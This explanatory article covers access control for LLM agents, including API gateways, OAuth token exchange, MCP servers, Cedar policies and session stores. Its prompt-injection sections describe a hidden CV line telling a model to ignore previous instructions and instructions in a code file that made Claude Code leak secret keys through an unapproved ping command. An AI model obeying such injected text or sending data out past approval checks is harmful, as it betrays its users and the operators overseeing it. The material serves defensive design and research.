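# Controlling which data LLM agents can reach, with API gateways and short-lived session stores

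## The parts of the system and the data they protect

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the next step and acts by calling tools. A tool can be a database search, an email service or almost any other software. Companies connect agents to their own systems because an agent needs to read the customer table, for example, to find out which customers owe money. But those systems also hold records that only some employees may read, and companies cannot count on a language model to follow those restrictions every time.

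Companies therefore put the limits in ordinary software around the model. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs, and an API gateway checks each request on its way to company data. A session store briefly keeps the agent's working data for one user.

### How an agent works

In an invented example, Mara is an analyst for a company's northern region. She asks an agent to list her overdue customers and email a summary to Jon, a colleague who covers another region. The company's customer table has 10,000 rows, of which 400 are Mara's. She may read only those 400, and Jon may not read any of them.

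The model itself never touches the table. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company behind the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model only asks and other software acts. For Mara's request it would run like this:

1. The application that runs the agent sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model receives for one step. At the start, this holds the company's instructions, Mara's request and a description of each available tool.
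2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. Here it might name a customer search, with the arguments "region: north" and "status: overdue".
3. The application, or a program behind it, runs the search.
4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains everything from before plus the search result.
5. The model writes another tool call, such as one that sends the email to Jon, or it writes a final answer and the loop ends.

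The model picks the arguments for the search tool. If it writes "region: all", the tool receives a well-formed request for all 10,000 rows, and only other software can refuse it. Each new request to the model repeats the earlier ones, so the customer rows are still in the context when the model writes the email.

Most tools run on the company's side of this exchange, but Anthropic runs its web search, web fetch and code execution tools on its own servers. One request from an application can trigger several searches there before a response comes back, and those searches do not pass through a gateway in the company's network.

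### Why access control is harder for agents

A conventional app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check that list against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed purpose to inspect. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent still needs to read the page but no longer needs to write.

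The permissions an agent needs are unknown until the user has typed the request, and the system has to work them out from a sentence that may be vague. Wiping the agent's context between tasks would be safer, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, observes that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

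The text an agent reads can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that turns the model against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in one CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. In Mara's case, a customer who can edit the notes on its own account could add a similar line there, and the search would bring it into the model's context.

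Programmers have largely solved a comparable problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They send the form's text to the database separately from the command, so the database can't run the text as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and only predicts what comes next. Training the model to favour its operator's instructions and marking outside text as data both make attacks harder, but there may never be a complete fix.

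That argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements, though Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar view. They add that a blanket ban on outside instructions would break agents, since an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. They also doubt that a low failure rate offers much protection, because if a model correctly refused 99% of improper requests (their illustrative figure), attackers would look for the other 1%.

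When language models only answered questions, a company could control what data came out by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco list several other ways data can leave an agent: the queries it writes, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and the notes it saves to memory. If an agent looks up one of Mara's customers on the web, it discloses the customer's name to the search provider, regardless of what its final answer to Mara contains.

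### Four older ideas about access

Long before LLM agents existed, computer scientists worked on how people who do not trust one another could share machines, and four of their ideas come up often in this field.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. Under it, Mara's agent can read only 400 of the 10,000 rows, so even a badly misled model cannot fetch the rest.

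Complete mediation comes from the same paper: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is behind each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by storing the result of an earlier check. If Mara moves to another department at noon, a permission that a component stored at 11:55 is out of date.

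A reference monitor is a single mechanism that checks a user's every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, set three requirements for it: nobody can tamper with it, it always runs, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson faulted one operating system of the day for having 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. A language model cannot be a reference monitor because people can tamper with its behaviour through the text it reads, and nobody can test it completely. A gateway might be one if no request can bypass it, but the system must also know who each user is.

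A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and uses the wrong one. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority to use for each file. An agent that holds a powerful company account and takes requests from Mara is in the same position. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

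### The components and what reaches each of them

A gateway is a service between the agent and its tools or data. It authenticates each request, meaning it establishes who is calling, then checks the request and forwards it. To authenticate, it uses an access token, a usually short-lived credential that specifies who may call which service and with what permissions. A gateway can also hide tools from the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a setup at GitHub in which an allow-list at the gateway determines which tools an agent can see. In the same setup, the agent's tool server can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions handles writes.

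The access rules can be kept outside the gateway. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the policy decision point, which determines whether a request is allowed, from the policy enforcement point, which applies that decision. Here the gateway is the enforcement point. It sends the decision point a description of the request, such as "Mara, through this agent, wants to search customers in the north", and forwards or blocks the call based on the decision. The decision depends on that description, so if the gateway leaves out the region, the decision point can't detect that the model requested customers in all regions.

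Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools and data sources. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It holds the full conversation, handles consent and authorisation decisions, and creates the clients. Each client talks to exactly one server, which offers tools such as the customer search.

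By design, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The email server therefore gets nothing from Mara's conversation except what the model puts into the email, and the customer server answers a search without being told that the next step is a message to Jon.

Since the July release, each request sent over the web has included the names of its method and tool in its headers, the short labelled lines that precede the body. A gateway can therefore allow or block a tool without reading the body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect that Mara's agent is calling the customer search, but not whether it is requesting 400 rows or 10,000.

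The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so each application has to keep any data that must last from one call to the next. It can do this with a session store, which is server-side storage for one session's working data. The server should delete the data when the session ends or a time limit passes. The customer server can save all 400 rows in the store and give the agent an identifier to pass back later, instead of putting the rows into the context. Anyone with the identifier can request the data, so, as the Agentic AI Foundation puts it, "Ownership has to be checked on every call".

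| Component | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, conversation, tool descriptions, tool results | The inner workings of the tools, and data that no tool has returned |
| Gateway | Tool calls on its route, with their access tokens, and usually the responses | The conversation behind a call, and calls that take another route |
| Policy decision point | The gateway's description of a request | Anything that the description omits |
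| MCP server | Calls addressed to it, with their arguments | The rest of the conversation, and what later happens to its results |
| Session store | Saved results and requests to read them | What an agent does with a copy after reading it |

The host handles more of the traffic than any other part of the system, since every call and result passes through it. But the host may be a desktop application that the company did not write and cannot inspect, which is one reason to enforce limits at a gateway the company runs.

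### Four ways the data can leak

In Mara's case, the agent gets an access token that lasts 10 minutes, and the session store keeps results for 30 minutes. The stored rows therefore remain for at least 20 minutes after the token used to fetch them expires. Data can leak at four points in this process.

As with Hardy's compiler, a request can run with the wrong authority. If the agent searches the customer table with a company-wide account instead of Mara's own permissions, the database returns all 10,000 rows because that account has a right to them, even if Mara doesn't.

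An agent can leak data through a command that no check covers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, a programming agent that asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had mistakenly let it run ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that ping looked up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker.

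Data in the session store can reach another user. Mara's 400 rows stay there for half an hour. If the store does not check whose data it is returning, a colleague in the south who presents the right identifier gets the rows, even though every check on Mara's original search worked. Lahjouji and Colaco warn of the same problem with an agent's long-term memory, where data from one user's session can surface in another user's.

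An agent can also send data it is permitted to read to someone who isn't entitled to it. Suppose Mara may read her customers' records and may email Jon, who isn't entitled to see them. An agent that pastes the records into an email to Jon uses only Mara's permissions, so a gateway that judges each call separately will allow both the read and the email. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling what happens to information after its release "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few computer systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agents, chosen to show a variety of weaknesses, and found a failure to control information flow in every one.

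## Whose permissions the agent uses

The credentials the agent presents determine which rows Mara's customer search returns. The agent can use a shared account, pass along Mara's own access token, or present a token that records that the agent is acting for her.

### Shared accounts, passed tokens and delegation

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. If the agent uses one, the customer service receives the same identity whether the request came from Mara or from a colleague in the south, so it can't apply Mara's limits. The agent's own code has to add a filter such as "region: north" to every search. *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls this a single point of failure. An attacker who manipulates the agent through prompt injection, or finds a bug in the filter, can reach the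 whole table. AWS still considers service accounts suitable for data that everyone in an organisation may read.

The agent could instead present the token Mara received when she signed in. The customer service would then apply her limits and return at most 400 rows. But nothing in the request would distinguish the agent from Mara. The agent could do everything she can, such as changing a customer's credit limit, and the service would log those actions as hers.

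Under delegation, the agent acts for Mara with a stated part of her permissions, and its token identifies both of them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the internet standard for obtaining such tokens, contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which the service can't tell the agent from the user. With a delegation token, the customer service can limit the agent to Mara's 400 rows, refuse it some actions that Mara could take, and log both names.

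### The rule for delegated rights

A short formula expresses how far an agent's rights should extend:

P_effective = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

Each P is a set of permissions, and the symbol ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. P_user is what Mara may do, P_agent is what the company lets this agent do for anyone, and P_task is what the current request needs. Suppose that 60 of Mara's 400 customers are overdue:

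| Set | Customer table | Email |
|---|---|---|
| P_user | Read and edit Mara's 400 rows | Read her mailbox, write to anyone |
| P_agent | Read all 10,000 rows | Write to colleagues |
| P_task | Read the 60 overdue rows in the north | Write to Jon |
| P_effective | Read those 60 rows | Write to Jon |

The agent can read data from every region because it serves analysts everywhere, but when it works for Mara, her permissions limit it to 400 rows and the task limits it further to 60. Mara can edit her rows, but the agent can't edit them for her because the company never gave it permission to.

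Each of the other two arrangements applies only one of the permission sets. A shared account gives the agent all of P_agent, which includes 10,000 rows. Mara's own token gives it all of P_user, which includes editing her customers' records and reading her mailbox.

Because P_task depends on what Mara typed, a company may let the model propose it. A prompt injection can then widen P_task, but never beyond what Mara and the agent are both allowed to do. If the company leaves P_task out, the agent can still only read 400 rows and write to colleagues.

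The formula doesn't stop the agent from sending Jon the rows, because reading them and writing to him are both in P_effective.

### How token exchange works

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the access tokens. Token exchange, which engineers also call RFC 8693 after its document number, lets an application trade the tokens it has for a new one that suits a particular service. For Mara's search it could run like this:

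1. Mara signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that identifies her. The agent also has a token that identifies itself.
2. The application sends both to the authorisation server. Mara's is the subject token, for the person the agent represents, and the agent's is the actor token, for the party that will act. The request also names the intended service, called the audience, and the permissions it seeks, called the scope.
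3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and the application's own credentials. Mara's token may contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party that is allowed to act for her, and the server can compare it with the actor token.
4. If company policy allows the request, the server returns a new token along with its type and its lifetime in seconds, here 600.
5. The application sends the new token to the customer service with the search. The service checks the token and applies Mara's limits.

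The new token contains claims, which are labelled statements about the token and the people or programs it concerns:

| Claim | Value for Mara's search | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Mara | The person whose rights the agent is using |
| act (actor) | The agent | The party using those rights |
| aud (audience) | The customer service | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | Read customers | The kinds of action it permits |
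| exp (expiry) | 10 minutes after issue | When it stops working |

Authorisation servers typically sign tokens, so a service can detect any change to the claims. However, the actor token is optional. Without it, the new token names Mara but no actor, so the exchange is impersonation.

The standard doesn't enforce the permission formula either. Jones and colleagues leave the new token's rights to the authorisation server's policy, and suggest giving tokens narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse. A scope such as "read customers" can't limit access to 60 specific rows. The customer service has to look up which rows belong to Mara, and either a gateway or the service itself has to compare the search's arguments with the task.

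An application can also accidentally request too much access. If it requests one token with the scopes "read" and "send" for both the customer service and the email service, the request covers both permissions at both services. That includes permission to read Mara's mailbox, when the task only needs to send one message. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

Once the server has issued the new token, that token's validity no longer depends on the old ones. If the company cancels Mara's sign-in token at noon, a delegation token issued at 11:55 can keep working until 12:05 unless the company has built a way to pass cancellations on. In the standard's examples, tokens last between one minute and one hour.

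The customer service may need to call a billing service to answer the search. It can exchange the token again, and the new "act" claim lists the customer service as the current actor, with the agent nested inside as an earlier one. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. The billing service therefore can't use the nested entry to apply limits specific to the agent, so the authorisation server has to include any such limits in the new token's scope.

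### How AWS passes on the user's identity

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. In AWS's example, Sales and Finance employees share one agent, but each department may see only its own data. An employee signs in through Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service, which puts the employee's department into two signed tokens. AgentCore checks the first token's signature, issuer, expiry and department, and rejects an invalid token before the agent's code runs. It then issues a workload access token, which ties the employee's identity to the agent's and works only with AgentCore's services.

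The customer records are in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, and the agent's own account doesn't have permission to read them. To get access, the agent has to send the employee's second token to AWS's credential service, which returns temporary credentials tagged with the employee's department. In AWS's sample code, these credentials last 15 minutes. The access policy compares the tag with the key of the requested records, so a Sales employee's credentials can't fetch Finance records regardless of what the model writes. The agent can't change the tag, because the credential service takes it from the signed token.

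Salesforce, an outside service where companies keep customer data, doesn't use Amazon's access rules, so AgentCore uses token exchange there:

1. The agent presents its workload token to a component called AgentCore Identity.
2. AgentCore Identity fetches the company's Salesforce application credentials from a secret store and sends Salesforce the employee's identity as the subject token.
3. Salesforce finds the matching user and returns a token for that user.
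4. The agent calls Salesforce with this token, and Salesforce's own sharing rules limit which records come back.

The agent's workload token covers only the employee who signed in, so the agent can't request a token for another employee. But AWS's instructions set the actor token to "None". AWS describes this as acting on behalf of the user, but under Jones and colleagues' definitions it is impersonation. Salesforce can apply the employee's limits, but the exchange doesn't give it a separate agent identity with tighter limits. The company therefore has to apply P_agent and P_task somewhere else.

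AWS offers this as a reference design and gives no test results. The design protects a store of searchable documents less well than some other sources, because the agent's own code still adds the department filter and a hijacked agent could leave it out.

### Why a token should work at only one service

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often sits between an agent and another company's API. The simplest way to build one is to forward whatever token the agent sends, unchanged, a practice called token passthrough. MCP forbids this, and the project's security guidance explains why.

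One danger is that an attacker who breaks into one service can use a shared token to reach others. If Mara's agent used the same token for email and customer searches, an attacker who took over the email server could use it to read her customer records. If a client's token also works directly at the API behind a server, the client can bypass that server's rate limits and request checks. The API's logs may also show an identity other than that of the server that forwarded the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

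Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the MCP server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject any token the authorisation server did not issue for it. An MCP server that calls another API needs a separate token for that call, which it can get through token exchange. Naming the MCP server restricts the token only if the authorisation server supports this feature.

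Many servers predate these rules. According to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation framework, adopted OAuth in March 2025 and has required clients to name the intended server since June 2025. Dhamsania warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions the protocol has since dropped. The July 2026 release tightened authorisation again, though the Agentic AI Foundation describes the changes as clarifications of long-established OAuth practice.

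### Servers that do not check who is calling

A server with valid credentials may use them for anyone who calls it. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. Suppose Mara authorises the customer server once, and the server reuses that authorisation for later calls without checking who makes them. A colleague in the south, or an attacker's agent on the same network, can then fetch her rows without stealing a credential.

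Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript and built a program to analyse them. The program found where each server started handling a tool call, followed the code to sensitive operations such as reading files or running commands, and looked for an authorisation check along that path. When a check's effect was unclear from the code, the program ran the server, called the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded.

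They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. Of these, 1,279 had tools with no authorisation check, 242 had tools that relied on a single saved check, and 1,639 had tools whose checks during operation were incomplete or inconsistent. Some servers fall into more than one group. The breakdown lists another 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither category. Of the servers classified as either vulnerable or secure, about 53% were vulnerable.

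Servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, did no better. Of the 66 that were classified, only 23 were secure. The program can make a secure server look vulnerable by missing an authorisation check. Its recall for detecting authorisation was 92.3% in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript.

The attack works on a vulnerable server only if the attacker can reach it and a legitimate user has already authorised it. In a separate analysis of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let attackers run commands remotely. They blame how developers build servers rather than the MCP specification, but add that a server can't rely on a language model to pass on the user's identity correctly.

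### Tying tool calls to a signed message

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that takes the user's identity from the user's messages instead of from the model. Mara's software signs each message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers her user name, the session, a digital fingerprint of the text, the time and a single-use number. By default, the gateway accepts a message only if its timestamp is within 300 seconds of the current time. It also rejects any number it has seen before, so an attacker can't resend a recorded message.

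The first valid message ties the session to Mara, and nobody else can send messages in it. Each tool call must include the identifier of her most recent valid message. If someone else writes in a shared document that Mara has approved a payment, the text has no effect on the gateway, because only a signature from Mara's key can establish her identity.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting it as attempted if the model made the dangerous call even once. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Each gateway decision took 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a call to the model. The gateway times exclude network delay, which would add to them if the gateway ran on another machine.

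The perfect result is weak evidence for signatures, because the gateway's policy denied the dangerous tools to everyone but the owner, and the test treated the caller as a non-owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and offers a better test, based on nine incidents from a published experiment with live agents. The full system blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner may use. Kodathala, the sole author, tested their own system and compared it with rebuilt versions of the competing designs, not the originals.

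Signatures also can't stop an attack that works through Mara's own session. The model reads instructions hidden in an account note after Mara has signed a valid message, so the tool calls that follow count as hers. In a banking test with attacks of this kind, Kodathala's gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker. A list of known payees blocked most of them, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

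### Credentials the agent never sees

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. If a token or password enters the model's context, copies can end up in conversation histories, logs and generated code. A credential vault avoids this by keeping the credential away from the agent, so even a hijacked agent can't reveal it. The agent selects a connector, such as the company's GitHub account, and describes the request. Trusted software outside the agent's environment adds the credential as the request leaves, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector.

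In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) at Corvic AI evaluated one such vault, their company's own Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. They ran code in the agent's environment and made 16 checks with expected results set beforehand, and all 16 passed.

A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential. Kenney and colleagues then searched the program's settings and 12 common file locations for the credential without finding it. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained it. Requests to OpenAI, an unrelated service, failed for lack of authentication, so the vault was not adding the GitHub credential to every request.

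A second connector, to a service that supplies economic data, failed because the vault put the key in a request header and the service expected it in the web address. The failed request did not expose the key. The study was small, and Kenney and colleagues did not test whether a redirect could send a credential to the wrong address, or verify how the vault encrypts credentials and separates its customers.

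A vault doesn't reduce what a credential permits. Kenney and colleagues scored each of eight threats out of 25, using their own judgement. They lowered the score for secrets that users paste into prompts from 25 to 4, but lowered the one for connectors with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. If the vault holds the password to a company-wide account, Mara's agent can still read 10,000 rows without seeing the password.

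### Standards work in late 2026

Engineers have proposed additions to token exchange through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an agent in a token, so companies rely on their own conventions. McGuinness proposes that every token separately identify the registered application, the user who gave permission and the party using the token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record and check the chain of agents or services that a request passes through, because the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving that chain from one exchange to the next. Both documents are drafts, not adopted standards, and expire on 1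 November and 17 December 2026 respectively.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. A NIST blog series on the subject began in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Between the two posts, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. But in mid-November the centre was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software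 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), which listed a draft project description as a future step.

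## How the gateway decides on a tool call

A valid token shows that an agent is acting for Mara, but the gateway must still decide whether to allow a particular search. It does this by comparing the call with rules the company wrote in advance.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the model calls the customer search with the arguments "region: north" and "status: overdue". A gateway can handle the call in this order:

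1. It verifies the token's signature, expiry and audience, and rejects the call if any of them is wrong.
2. It builds the decision input, a structured description of who is calling, which tool they want and with what arguments.
3. It sends this description to the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules and answers "allow" or "deny".
4. If the answer is "deny", the gateway returns an error to the agent, and the customer service never receives the call. If no answer comes, the outcome depends on whether the company set the gateway to fail open or closed.
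5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway attaches the credential that the customer service expects and forwards the call.
6. It records the caller, the tool and the decision in a log.

The decision input combines facts from trusted sources with text that the model wrote:

| Part | Value for Mara's search | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who) | Mara, region north | The signed token |
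| Action (what) | Customer search | The tool call |
| Resource (where) | The sales gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context (details) | Region north, status overdue | Arguments that the model wrote |

Some gateways also rewrite requests. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes an interceptor, a small program that replaces the user's token with credentials for a single tenant (one customer or unit on shared infrastructure). The interceptor also adds information that the rules need. The gateway applies its rules after the interceptor runs, so it checks the request that it will actually forward. In Mara's case, an interceptor could set the region to "north" regardless of what the model had written.

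The gateway's rules are only as reliable as the caller identity it receives. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira, where each request carries a key and the name of a profile that lists the permitted tools. If the key isn't tied to a profile, anyone who has it, including someone who stole it, can name any profile.

### A policy for Mara's search

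Companies can write the rules in a policy language such as Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source, or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent decision engine. AWS's gateway uses Cedar and generates the vocabulary for the rules from the tools. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each tool becomes an action, the tool's arguments appear under `context.input`, and claims from the user's token become tags on the principal.

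These two rules permit Mara's search and deny an export. The tool names are invented, and the long string identifies the company's gateway.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Customers___search",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-2:123456789012:gateway/sales"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("region") &&
  context.input.region == principal.getTag("region")
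};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Customers___export",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-2:123456789012:gateway/sales"
);
```

The first rule allows a search only if the region in the call matches the region in the caller's token. The model writes the region in the call, but it can't change the token. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends Cedar partly because one rule can use data from both the call and the token.

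Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. The policy therefore gives these answers:

| Tool call | Matching rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search, region north | permit | Allow |
| Search, region all | none | Deny |
| Export, region north | forbid | Deny |
| Change a credit limit | none | Deny |

Cedar would deny the export even without the second rule. The rule is there in case somebody later adds a broad permission, such as "analysts may use all customer tools".

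The policy sets no limits for the current task, so it would allow a search for all 400 of Mara's customers. It also checks the call's arguments, not the rows returned, so a search tool that ignored its region argument could still return all 10,000 customers unless something else filtered the rows.

### Rules on destination and rate

The destination of a tool call is often one of its arguments, so a rule can check it. A rule for the email tool could require `context.input.to like "*@company.example"`, which would stop the agent from emailing anyone outside the company but still let it email Jon.

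Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. Cedar can't express them because it evaluates each request alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) reported on Dogwood, a new AWS language that adds this history. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a sale, cap the number of calls in an hour or keep a running total below a limit. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the same session, so it can't send money to an account number the model invented.

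Rate rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose a company caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when the gateway checks them. The rule would deny the third if it added up requested transfers instead, which InfoQ notes is a one-word change.

The count also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, starting a new session starts a new count. If a rule allowed 20 customer searches an hour, software that opened a new session after every 20 searches could search without limit. The history can cover at most 24 hours.

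Cedar is simple enough for software to prove facts about a whole set of rules, such as whether any request could get past them. That analysis doesn't work on rules that depend on history, which is another drawback of Dogwood's extra power.

### Why the gateway checks twice

An agent usually begins by asking which tools are available, and the gateway can leave out those the caller may not use. The model hasn't written any arguments at this point, so the gateway lists a tool if the rules would permit at least one possible call to it, as AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains. Mara's agent would find the customer search on its list, even though the rules deny a search of all regions. It wouldn't find the export tool, because the rules deny every export.

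The gateway has to check again when the agent makes a call, because it doesn't have the arguments until then. The model may also name a tool that was never on its list, by guessing or because a prompt injection supplied the name. Mara's permissions may also have changed since the agent fetched the list. If the call-time check fails, AWS's gateway returns an error with the reason, which the model can read before trying something else.

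AWS's policies cover only tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, which are data that an application reads directly, and the gateway always allows requests for them. If the customer server published its table as a resource, the policy above wouldn't protect it. The company would need another control, such as an interceptor, which AWS says can restrict other kinds of MCP request.

### Filtered tool lists since July 2026

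Before MCP's July 2026 release, a server could change its tool list during a connection. For example, a database server might reveal its query tool only after the agent had called a "connect" tool. Since that release, the list can't depend on the connection or change as a side effect of an earlier call, a rule Alexander (2026) proposed in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*.

A server may still filter by role. Each request carries its own credentials, so the server can return one list for Mara's token and another for a finance manager's.

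The release also requires every tool list to carry two caching fields. `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds a client may treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` is either "public" or "private". Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), any client or shared gateway may store a public list and serve it to any user, even if the original request needed a token. A private list may be reused only in the same authorisation context, so a different access token needs a separate cache.

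A role-filtered list must therefore be marked private. If a server marked Mara's list as public by mistake, a shared cache could give it to the finance manager, who would learn the names of Mara's tools and might not find their own. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* describes a safe default in the project's Python SDK, which is to mark every result as private and immediately out of date.

A private list can still be stale, because a client may reuse it for five minutes if its `ttlMs` is 300,000. If Mara loses access to the search after one minute, her agent may keep offering it to the model for another four, and only the call-time check will stop the call. HKU SPACE's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*, another AWS repost, describes customers who forbid caching filtered lists for this reason.

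### Instructing the model or hiding the tools

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested how well it works to tell the model which tools it may use instead of filtering them. The test used a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub. Each tool belonged to a domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent had permission for one domain.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a tool from another domain. They fell into four equal groups:

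- Direct requests named the forbidden operation.
- Indirect requests implied it.
- Role escalation tasks claimed special authority. In one, a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.
- Multi-step tasks began with a harmless request and followed it with a forbidden one.

Each model received between 71 and 182 tools from both domains and had to choose one. In one condition it received no guidance. In another, its instructions listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the last, a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. This is how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

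| Model | No guidance | Explicit allowlist | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist results are the better test of obedience, because the models in the "no guidance" column hadn't been told which tools were forbidden. Instructions helped every model, but by very different amounts, and no model's rate of forbidden choices fell to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the role escalation tasks, down from 96% without guidance. On indirect requests, though, Qwen chose forbidden tools slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%).

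The design guarantees the zeros, because a model that must choose from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it. The result would be the same for any model and any set of tasks. It also doesn't measure misuse of permitted tools, such as Mara's customer search and email.

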